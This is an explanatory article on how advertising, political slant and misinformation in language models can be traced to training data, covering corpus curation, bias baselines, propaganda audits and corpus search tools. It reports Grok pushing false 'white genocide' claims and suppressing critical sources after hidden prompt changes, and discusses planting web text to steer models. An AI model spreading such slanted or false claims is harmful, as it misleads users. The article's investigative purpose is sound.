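# Tracing advertising, political slant and misinformation in a language model to its training data

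## What it means to say that a leaning comes from training data

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model learns to predict from a collection of text called its training corpus. For the largest models, the corpus contains trillions of words, most of them from the web.

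Web text reflects the tastes, interests and mistakes of the people who wrote it. So when a chatbot keeps recommending one brand, sides with one party or repeats a falsehood, people often blame its training data. A leaning is a consistent tilt in a model's answers, measured against a stated baseline. To say that a leaning comes from training data is to claim that people wrote certain documents, a developer collected and kept them, and training on them changed the answers. Text can drop out at any of these steps, and other influences can also affect the answers.

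### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

Suppose a small shop publishes a page headed "Why we recommend Brindlow printers". Brindlow is an invented brand of cheap office printer, and the shop earns a commission on each one it sells. The page consists of a few hundred words of praise, a banner advertisement and a footer.

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, must first find the Brindlow page. The best-known public archive of such copies is Common Crawl, which developers use to build many training corpora. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that two weeks of crawling that month saved 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. Common Crawl releases a new crawl nearly every month and none covers the whole web, so the Brindlow page may appear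 in twenty crawls or in none.

Developers then curate the crawled pages, filtering, deduplicating and selecting them to make a training corpus. Most leading developers do not publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so in full for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that began with 104 crawls holding 252.6 billion documents. Filters against spam sites, adult content, odd lengths, repetitive text and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as one article on many sites under different headers, left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across the collection, leaving 9.7 billion. Software then sorted the documents into 24 topics and scored each for quality. The team dropped low-scoring text and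 repeated the best up to seven times. The pretraining mix included 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one for every eighty at the start, and they supplied 76 per cent of its tokens (words or pieces of words).

The Brindlow page would probably lose its banner and footer. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes another corpus built from Common Crawl, where text extraction strips out headers, footers and "advertisement noise". But the praise is in the body of the page, and filters of this sort catch spam, which doesn't include everything that somebody profits from. The page might even score well with a quality classifier. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs on question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and a careful explanation of which printer to buy resembles those. Deduplication matters more to an advertiser. If Brindlow paid five hundred sites to run the same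 article, one copy or a handful would survive, but five hundred differently worded articles could all get through.

The same page can also enter a corpus through several source collections. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) notes that three widely used collections, Dolma 3 CC, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, derive from Common Crawl. Deduplicating the paper's pooled sources removed 11.6 per cent of the tokens, most of them overlap between such derivatives.

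Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, so that the token which really came next becomes a little more probable. For a document of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity to be made small is

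−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the sum of the model's surprise at each token given the ones before it. After the words "the best cheap office printer is the", the shop's page pushes the weights a very small distance towards "Brindlow". Billions of other documents push them too, in all directions. What remains of the page is usually its share of that sum, although models do memorise some texts nearly word for word.

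This stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little practice as an assistant. Before its base model was finished, Olmo 3 went through a further round of training on 100 billion selected tokens, 22.5 per cent of which came from a high-quality subset of Common Crawl. The shop's page could therefore appear in the training data a second time.

In post-training, the later stages of training, the model learns how to respond from example answers and ratings. These are also training data, and they can create a leaning without any contribution from web text. If raters prefer one confident recommendation to a list of five printers, the model will learn to name one, which may be whichever brand it was slightly more likely to name after pretraining.

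The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other components. Two of the things that operators add, the system prompt and retrieval, can each produce a leaning on their own. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's question. In retrieval, the system fetches web pages or documents while answering. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system attaches these documents to the user's question and asks the model to answer from them. A chatbot that has just fetched the shop's page can therefore praise Brindlow even if its weights contain nothing about the brand.

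### Advertising, political slant and misinformation

Advertising is promotion that someone pays for or profits from. Political slant is a bias towards a party, ideology or government. Misinformation is a false claim of fact. These definitions depend on different things (money, political direction and truth), so a single text can meet two or all three. A text can meet any of them without its writer having meant harm.

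Suppose a hobbyist who sincerely admires a Brindlow printer writes about it on a platform that turns product names into commission links. The platform profits, so the post is advertising. If the hobbyist copies an outdated figure for how many pages a cartridge prints, the post is also misinformation. A reporter in a country that forbids criticism of the government might cover the opening of a state-owned Brindlow factory as a success for the ruling party. The reporter wrote what the law allowed, but the article is slanted, and it also promotes a product that earns the state money. The editor of a local newsletter might misread a table of votes and report that the opposition tried to close the factory. The editor didn't lie, but the report is both false and slanted against a party.

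The law can produce slant on a large scale in this way. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a multilingual model, cites Russian restrictions on publishing, including the 2023 extension of the rules on "LGBT propaganda". Russian-language pages on such subjects disproportionately carry the state-endorsed view, because writers with other views face punishment. In languages with little web text, state media can make up a large share of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counts as state media any news outlet that a national government owns, operates or heavily influences, and puts such outlets' share of all Uyghur web data as high as 17.8 per cent.

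Someone who has only the text can sometimes check whether a claim is true. Judging whether the text is slanted requires a baseline, and people disagree about what the baseline should be. A reader usually can't tell from the text whether someone paid for it.

### The five premises

Somebody who says that a chatbot praises Brindlow because of planted web pages is making five claims at once:

1. The model has the leaning.
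2. The material is in a corpus.
3. The developer trained this model on that material.
4. The material caused the leaning.
5. Someone placed the material there on purpose, to change what models say.

People tend to hear evidence for one of these as evidence for the next. The printer case shows why that is unsafe.

If a chatbot names Brindlow in 60 of 100 answers about which printer to buy, while independent reviewers put it first in 10 of 100 comparisons, the chatbot has a leaning towards Brindlow. Yet a search of every available corpus might find no praise of the brand. The leaning might instead come from the system prompt, if the operator is an office-supply retailer that told the model to favour house brands.

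A search might find four thousand highly favorable pages in Common Crawl that the model never trained on. The developer may have excluded the sites that carry them, or may have stopped collecting text in 2024, before the pages were published in 2025.

Exposure, the fact that a given model was trained on a given text, doesn't show that the text caused the leaning either. Suppose the developer confirms that all four thousand promotional pages were in the training run, then trains a second model without them, and the second model recommends Brindlow just as often. The pages made no difference, and the habit may have come from praise for the printers in repair forums and consumer magazines in the corpus, or from post-training.

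If the second model instead treats Brindlow like any other brand, the pages caused the leaning. That doesn't mean anyone was trying to influence a chatbot. Hobbyists may have written the pages, or Brindlow's marketing staff may have written them in 2015 for human buyers.

The premises are not fully linked, because a purpose can exist without an effect. Brindlow could publish a thousand pages aimed at AI crawlers, for example, and curation could discard every one. Purpose is a fact about people, so evidence for it has to come largely from what they did.

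The full accusation, though, requires all five premises to be true. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 33 per cent sure of the accusation (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The most thorough real attempt so far concerns governments. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies to argue that state control of the press alters what chatbots say about politics. They found Chinese state-coordinated news in open corpora and got commercial models to reproduce some of it. When they added more of it to an open model's training data, the model gave more pro-government answers. They also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and in English. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for the political science site Good Authority, the team concede that no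 single study proves the claim. The causal experiment used a model they could train themselves, so causation in the commercial models remains an inference, though a well-supported one. On the fifth premise, they report no evidence that governments had set out to influence models, though a state that silences critics at home changes the training data as a by-product.

### Who makes the claim, and what hangs on it

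Developers make this claim about their rivals' models and their own. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the announcement of a family of models, states that all leading models have historically "leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and that this is "due to the types of training data available on the internet". This asserts four of the five premises about all leading models, including those of competitors whose training data is secret. The announcement gives figures for how often Llama models refuse political questions or answer with a strong lean, but none about the training data. Experts in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) also traced much of the bias to training data, but stressed that so much of that data is in American English, with the outlook that comes with the language.

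How a developer should fix a leaning depends on where it comes from. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, complained of "far too much garbage" in uncorrected training data. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, he proposed having Grok rewrite the corpus and then retraining Grok on the result. If the unwanted answers come from post-training or a system prompt, that enormous amount of work would not address their cause. The TildeOpen developers took the narrower step of filtering Russian state propaganda out of their data. They cited a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed in 2024.

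Regulators care about the cause of a slant because the law may treat one that a company chose differently from one that its model absorbed from training data. On 1 July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, published a proposed policy statement on AI. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the statement addresses companies that steer outputs towards undisclosed ideological objectives which consumers neither request nor reasonably expect. Such steering may count as deception. A hidden line in a system prompt easily fits this description, but a slant absorbed from a billion web pages does not fit it well unless the developer chose the pages with that slant in mind. The FTC also objects to state laws, such as Colorado's, that it believes push companies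 to alter outputs for ideological ends.

Journalists can usually see a chatbot's answers but not its training data. The Associated Press article *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (July 2026) covered a study in which major models tended to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. A refusal alone supports only the first premise, since a developer can teach refusals in post-training. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) holds that the causes are worth knowing because a growing number of people get their news from chatbots.

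Common Crawl tells businesses on its blog that their content needs to be in AI training data if customers are to find them, and it offers a free guide to checking whether AI systems can reach a site. A company that follows this advice is doing what companies have long done with search engines, but it may one day be accused of planting material. A rival that shows only that the company's pages are in Common Crawl will have established just the second premise.

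## Whether the model has the leaning, and whether it lies in the weights

Before searching the training corpus for praise of Brindlow, investigators have to show that the chatbot favours the brand and that the preference is in its weights, because training documents can affect an answer only through the weights.

To measure a leaning, a tester asks one question many times, or many similar questions, and counts the answers that go one way. The leaning is the gap between that share and the share under a baseline:

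leaning = share of the model's answers − share under the baseline.

If the chatbot names Brindlow in 60 of 100 answers and reviewers put Brindlow first in 10 of 100 comparisons, the chatbot has a leaning of 50 percentage points. When the chatbot's true share is 60 per cent, a run of 100 answers will usually name Brindlow between 50 and 70 times, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points but could explain a gap of 5. The reviewers' figure is a bigger source of difficulty than chance, because somebody has to choose what to use as the baseline.

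### Choosing a baseline

Suppose we ask a model 100 times whether the government should put a tariff on imported printers, and 70 of its answers oppose the tariff. The figures in this example are invented.

| Baseline | Share opposing the tariff | Leaning of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Political midpoint | 50% | 20 points against the tariff |
| National opinion poll | 70% | none |
| Studies finding that the tariff would do net harm | 90% | 20 points for the tariff |
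| The same model, asked in another language | 55% | 15 points against the tariff, compared with that language |

The answers are the same in every row, yet a campaigner for tariffs could publish the first result and an opponent the third, both with correct counts.

Comparing a model with the political midpoint suits a complaint that a company promised neutrality and didn't deliver it, but the midpoint differs between countries. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that even conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept public health care. A model that defends public health care is near the centre in London but on the left in Houston. Researchers can choose questions to fit the country. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues, for example, asked chatbots to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which match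 voters with politicians (described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, 2026).

Other researchers compare a model with the public. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT's answers with those of the average American and found a mismatch in values. The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which public is chosen. For example, The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that two models argued against the death penalty, although a majority of Americans have supported it for decades. The same answer might not stand out in a country that abolished the penalty long ago.

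Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, reports that a Stanford team put 30 current issues to 24 models and asked Americans to judge the answers. The team collected over 180,000 judgments, and respondents saw political bias in leading models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. These judgments measure how slanted an answer seems to readers, which matters to a company selling chatbots. But an answer can seem slanted because it contradicts a reader's false belief.

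For factual claims, the evidence is a better baseline than opinion or the midpoint between opposing views, because a model that takes a position halfway between a truth and a falsehood misinforms people. But evidence can't settle whether the state should execute murderers, and many political questions mix facts with values.

Comparing languages avoids some of these arguments. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. Both rates are too high when judged against the evidence, and the choice of political centre cannot explain the 9-point gap between them. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tests models on Russian disinformation in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Its hypothesis is that the training corpora for those languages give systematically different accounts of history.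 A gap between languages fits that hypothesis, but post-training could also produce one if the developer trained the model to resist falsehoods mostly in English.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, instead measures how evenly a model treats opposing political views. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* describes the test, which uses pairs of prompts, one favouring a left-leaning view and the other a right-leaning one. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic acknowledged that people do not agree on a definition of political bias. A model could score well by writing an equally good essay for each side, yet still pick the same side whenever a user asked it to choose.

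### How the form of the question changes the result

A forced-choice test makes a model pick from set answers, such as "agree" and "disagree". In an open-ended test, the model writes freely, and a person or another model scores the text. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 55 per cent and "disagree" 45 per cent. If the software always picks the more likely answer, the model will agree every time, and a slight preference will look like a strong one. In an open-ended test, the same model might write a balanced essay on the subject.

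Forced choice can also hide a leaning. Rozado (2025) tested the same models with four methods in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. The first method counted two-word terms typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, using 1,000 terms for each party. The second had a model label policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and the third scored how warmly models wrote about 290 public figures. The fourth gave each model three forced-choice political quizzes, ten times each. Conversational models leaned left on all four. Base models came out near the centre on the quizzes but mildly left on the other three, and Rozado suspects that their quiz answers, which were often incoherent, were too noisy to show the leaning.

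Unlike the quizzes, the phrase count has been checked against an independent rating of slant. When Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results correlated strongly (r = 0.80) with each outlet's rating. The count could still overstate a Democratic leaning, because Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year".

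Even open-ended tests miss a leaning if they score the wrong thing. A writer can, for example, get every fact right and still take a side by choosing between two names for a town. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined writing about the war in Ukraine for features such as framing, emotional manipulation and the choice of place names, and found stable leanings in models that looked neutral on conventional tests.

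The best-known recent test of political leaning falls between the two forms. In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reported on 180 answers from six models to questions that researchers had designed. The models had to answer in 30 words, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5, which powers ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers. The figure was 70 per cent for DeepSeek, 50 per cent for the openly conservative Arya and 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

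Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* also gives figures for Grok (40 per cent of answers left only, 33 right only, 27 both) and Gemini (7 per cent left only, 93 both). Grok took a single side in almost three quarters of its answers, while Gemini nearly always gave both sides. Subtracting the right-only share from the left-only share hides this difference, because both models then score 7 points to the left.

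The LessWrong essay reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude, then removed the test's restrictions one after another. The last step dropped questions with a fringe position on one side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and kept only those on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

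| Conditions of the test | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

So most of the headline figure for GPT-5.5 came from how the Post asked its questions and which topics it chose. But when the scoring also counted answers that gave both sides but preferred one, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers still showed some preference for the left. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to score models from the same two companies, so its results should be treated with caution. Its author also checked 30 of the scores by hand, without seeing them first, and agreed with every one.

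The Post set out to test the models behind the products, but its own system prompt also affected the results. Removing the prompt made such a difference that the author tested its sentences separately. The sentence "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter more than the instruction to write for ninth-graders, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side, though the differences were within the margin of error.

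### Four places a leaning can come from

A recommendation of Brindlow in a chatbot window may come from the weights, the system prompt, retrieval or an advertisement that the product inserts. Advertisements are the newest of these sources. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them in ChatGPT with some users in the United States. It said they would appear below the answer with a label, and promised that they would not influence the answer. Brindlow can then buy a place on the screen without changing the model. A tester who counts brand names across the whole screen will measure a leaning that the model doesn't have, so the advertisement and the answer need separate counts. To check OpenAI's promise, the tester can put the same questions to accounts with and without advertising and compare only the answers, which might differ if the product fed the advertiser's text to the model.

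For the other three, the tester removes one influence at a time. Suppose the chatbot's own answers name Brindlow 60 times in 100 in the ordinary app and 57 times with web search switched off. The tester then leaves the system prompt empty and sends the questions through the developer's programming interface, which lets outside software use the model without the app, and Brindlow appears 22 times. Of the 50 points of leaning, about 3 came from retrieval and about 35 from the system prompt, which leaves 12 for the weights. This split is rough because the influences interact. For example, an instruction to favour house brands may also change what the chatbot searches for.

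Those 12 points could come from pretraining or post-training, and comparing the base model with the finished one helps to separate the two. A base model is bad at answering questions, so the tester gives both models the start of a sentence, "The best cheap office printer is the", and records the probability of each next word. If "Brindlow" gets 12 per cent from the base model and 22 per cent from the finished one, post-training added most of the preference. The search for the cause should then begin with the example answers and ratings used in post-training, since searching billions of web pages would probably be a waste of time.

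A tester can do all this on their own computer with an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. With a commercial chatbot, the tester can change only the settings the company provides. The company may add its own instructions even when the tester's system prompt is empty, and the leading closed developers generally don't offer their base models to the public.

Rozado's measurements are the closest to this comparison for politics. On the combined score, every base model was less biased than the least biased conversational model. Taken at face value, this means post-training supplied most of the leftward slant, which fits poorly with Meta's statement that the slant is due to the data available on the internet. But incoherent answers make a base model look more moderate than it is. If 30 per cent of a base model's answers make sense and 80 per cent of those lean left, while the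 incoherent answers split evenly between left and right by chance, the measured left-leaning share is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59 per cent. Rozado acknowledges that a strong leaning could appear mild for this reason.

Post-training can also give a model a leaning without anyone supplying slanted examples. The LessWrong essay cites a 2024 experiment by Fulay and colleagues on reward models, which score answers during post-training. Reward models trained only to prefer truthful answers tended to lean modestly to the left.

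### Grok's instructions

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even in replies to unrelated questions. Searching a web corpus for the phrase would almost certainly have turned up pages promoting the claim. An investigator could have matched Grok's wording to those pages, shown that they predated Grok's training and published a convincing account of how propaganda had got into a chatbot.

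Tracing Grok's responses about South African race relations to its training data would have identified the wrong cause. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's explanation that, at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The instruction applied "even if the query is unrelated", according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok later questioned the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed that to the same change.

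Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) also describes a similar incident earlier that year, in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

In May, before xAI explained Grok's behaviour, two clues suggested that it came from the system prompt rather than the weights. It started suddenly, and it appeared whatever the question was. Changing a prompt takes minutes, but a change in the training corpus reaches users only when the company trains and releases new weights. A leaning absorbed from web pages about South Africa should also show up mainly in answers about South Africa. After the incident, xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can now check them for an instruction that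 would cause such behaviour, provided the published prompt is the one in use.

A second case, two months later, is harder to attribute to either the weights or the instructions alone. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive after Grok produced toxic answers. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, wasn't surprised, because developers first train these models on unfiltered online data. He thought the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce such material. If he is right, the instructions brought out content that was already in the weights. Inspecting the corpus might show where Grok had learned to write that way, but it wouldn't explain why the toxic answers started that week.

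### Audits of propaganda and partisan sources

Audits of how often AI tools repeat Russian propaganda have produced very different numbers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading AI tools for NewsGuard in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, and found that they repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, 33 per cent of the time. In December 2026, Greene and Shapiro (2026) reported in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that fewer than 10 per cent of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

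In a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Greene and Shapiro used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reporting on Ukraine. They asked five models each question about three times, collecting nearly 90,000 responses. The software checked whether each response repeated a propaganda narrative, gave the Kremlin's perspective without correction or cited a Kremlin-linked site. More than half of the responses that gave the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

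Much of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the use of innocent, leading and malign prompts. A leading prompt assumes that the false claim is true, and a malign one comes from a user who is trying to produce propaganda. AI-Radar's *The Challenge of Disinformation and Large Language Models* describes an Estonian benchmark with the same three styles. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 5 per cent of answers to innocent prompts, 25 per cent to leading ones and 70 per cent to malign ones. The average is 33 per cent, though someone who asks an innocent question gets the falsehood only 5 per cent of the time. NewsGuard argues that real users do arrive with agendas, which is a good reason to test leading and malign prompts. But a model that writes propaganda on request is following instructions, so this is weak evidence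 of its own leaning.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, fault earlier work for using few questions, not showing how it chose them and ignoring how a model's answers vary between attempts. The choice of claims also matters. In a small test, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that Russian sites had manipulated chatbots by flooding the web. They attributed references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in the available information. If only propagandists have written about an invented scandal, a search for it will find mostly propaganda, and an audit made up of such scandals will test only topics with these gaps.

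Greene and Shapiro's three measures also reflect different parts of a chatbot. A citation usually comes from retrieval, while a repeated narrative may come from the weights or from a page the chatbot has just read. They found that Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with the Kremlin's positions. A single "propaganda" score would have hidden these separate results. Even so, the low rates don't show how much of the remaining alignment is in the weights.

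Several other audits count only citations. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, investigated chatbots that surface Russian state media, and Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported that researchers had found something similar. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, chose citations for *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) because it could count them, whereas it found no universal standard for bias. The report suggests that state media do well because leading newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block AI crawlers, while outlets from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read. The same imbalance could affect training corpora, but counting citations can't show whether it has.

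NewsGuard's audit before the 2026 US midterm elections has the same limit. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 per cent of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it had a commercial interest in pointing this out. The count doesn't show that the answers were slanted, since a chatbot might cite a partisan site for the date of a debate. To find out whether the models themselves favoured a candidate, NewsGuard would have had to ask the same questions with search switched off and score the answers for slant.

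## Finding slanted or false material in a training corpus

If tests trace part of a chatbot's preference for Brindlow to its weights, investigators next look for training text that could have produced that preference. Nobody can read a whole training corpus. The cleaned web collection behind Olmo 3 holds 9.7 billion documents, which would take one person more than 18,000 years to read at one a minute around the clock. Investigators instead count the websites that the documents came from, search for exact phrases, or have software classify a random sample. All three methods require a copy of the corpus, so nearly all the results concern corpora that their makers have published.

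### Counting source websites

Many corpora keep the web address of each document. A program can reduce each address to its domain, such as nytimes.com, and count the documents from each domain. With a list that rates news sites for slant or accuracy, an investigator can then calculate how much of the news in the corpus comes from each kind of site. In 2023 the Washington Post examined the websites in C4, a corpus that Google built from Common Crawl, and found propaganda and conspiracy sites among them.

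Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools to count and search ten large corpora, more than 35 terabytes in all. They counted domains only in the five corpora that included page addresses. The New York Times supplied more pages to C4 than any other site, yet its share was below 0.05 per cent, so even the thousand largest sites together supply less than half of C4. Lists of rated news outlets contain a few thousand names, and most of the web consists of shops, blogs and forums that nobody has rated.

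The result also depends on what the investigator counts. When Elazar and colleagues counted tokens instead of pages, Google's patent site was the largest source in C4. Duplicates can also distort a count, and they made up about half the documents in another corpus, RedPajama.

A rating for a whole site is a poor guide to any one page. State newspapers print accurate football results, and respectable newspapers publish paid supplements on the same domain as their reporting. Site ratings would also miss the shop that praises Brindlow for a commission, because no list of rated sites would include it.

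Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 domains known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325. This establishes the second premise for Common Crawl, but the count treats a domain with one page the same as a domain with a million. Most well-known websites would probably appear too, since a single crawl includes pages from 33 million domains. The share of Chinese-language text that comes from domains following these controls would be more informative, and Waight and colleagues later estimated something close to it for CulturaX, an open corpus.

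Ahmed and colleagues also looked for the effect in chatbots by asking the same questions in Simplified characters, the standard script in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording and grammar were identical, so translation could not explain differences in the answers. Asked in Simplified characters about the Uyghurs, ChatGPT wrote mostly about farming, music and festivals, and ended with a mention of "tense relations" with Han people. In Traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide. Every model the team tested showed some bias of this kind. Censored training text would produce such a pattern, but the team acknowledge that little is known for certain about what these models were trained on.

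### What remains when news sites block crawlers

The mix of websites in new crawls is also changing, because many publishers now refuse to let AI companies collect their pages. They do this mainly through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages of a site. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 per cent in September 2023.

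Between 40 and 50 per cent of the reputable sites blocked CCBot, the crawler that collects pages for Common Crawl, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the misinformation sites. If every site on the two lists had the same number of pages, and 45 per cent of the reputable sites and 5 per cent of the misinformation sites blocked CCBot, the blocking alone would raise the misinformation sites' share of the available pages from 17 to 27 per cent.

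The effect on a training corpus could be much smaller. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured permissions but did not examine any corpus. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, although earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally obey it. A developer can also buy articles from a publisher or filter out misinformation sites during curation. Blocking crawlers also doesn't remove pages that Common Crawl has already saved. Olmo 3 drew on 104 crawls, many of which took place before publishers began to object. The imbalance should be worst for recent events, which older crawls don't cover.

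### Searching for exact phrases

An investigator who knows what to look for can search the text itself. Reading trillions of words from start to finish for each query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a kind called a suffix array. To see how it works, take a corpus that consists of the words "buy Brindlow or buy ink". Start at each word in turn, read to the end, and put the five results in alphabetical order:

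- Brindlow or buy ink
- buy Brindlow or buy ink
- buy ink
- ink
- or buy ink

The two occurrences of "buy" are now next to each other. The index stores only the starting positions, in this order. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and calculates the number of entries in that range. Each check halves the part of the list left to search, so finding either end takes about forty checks even in a list of a trillion positions. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. Counting a phrase in the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was.

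However, this index takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed version that takes up only 44 per cent as much space as the text. Its developers used it to index 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025, in 50 days on one large machine. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 days on one machine, or 19 hours on 1,500. A well-funded laboratory could do this, but most journalists could not.

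Both tools find only exact strings. A search for "Brindlow makes the best cheap printer" will miss "for a low-cost office machine, you can't beat a Brindlow". A search for "Brindlow" alone will find both, along with every manual, complaint and lawsuit that mentions the company. The number of hits means little without the number for rival brands, because a company that sells more printers will usually get more mentions.

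Lightly edited copies are easier to find than complete rewrites. To check whether exam questions for AI models had leaked on to the web, Infini-gram mini cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and measured the share that occurred in the corpus. It classed a question as clean if the share was below 20 per cent and as contaminated if it was 80 per cent or more. An investigator could test a Brindlow press release in the same way. Most of the pieces would match if the corpus contained a copy with a new headline and a few changed words, but almost none would match a complete rewrite. This gap is serious because a language model can produce hundreds of complete rewrites in an afternoon.

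### Why false claims are harder to find than slant

Slant often shows in vocabulary. Rozado could measure it by counting phrases because Democrats and Republicans in Congress favour different terms. False statements, however, have no distinctive vocabulary. "The cartridge prints 2,000 pages" and "the cartridge prints 3,000 pages" differ by one digit, and a reader can't tell from the wording which is true. The correct number may also change if the company redesigns the cartridge.

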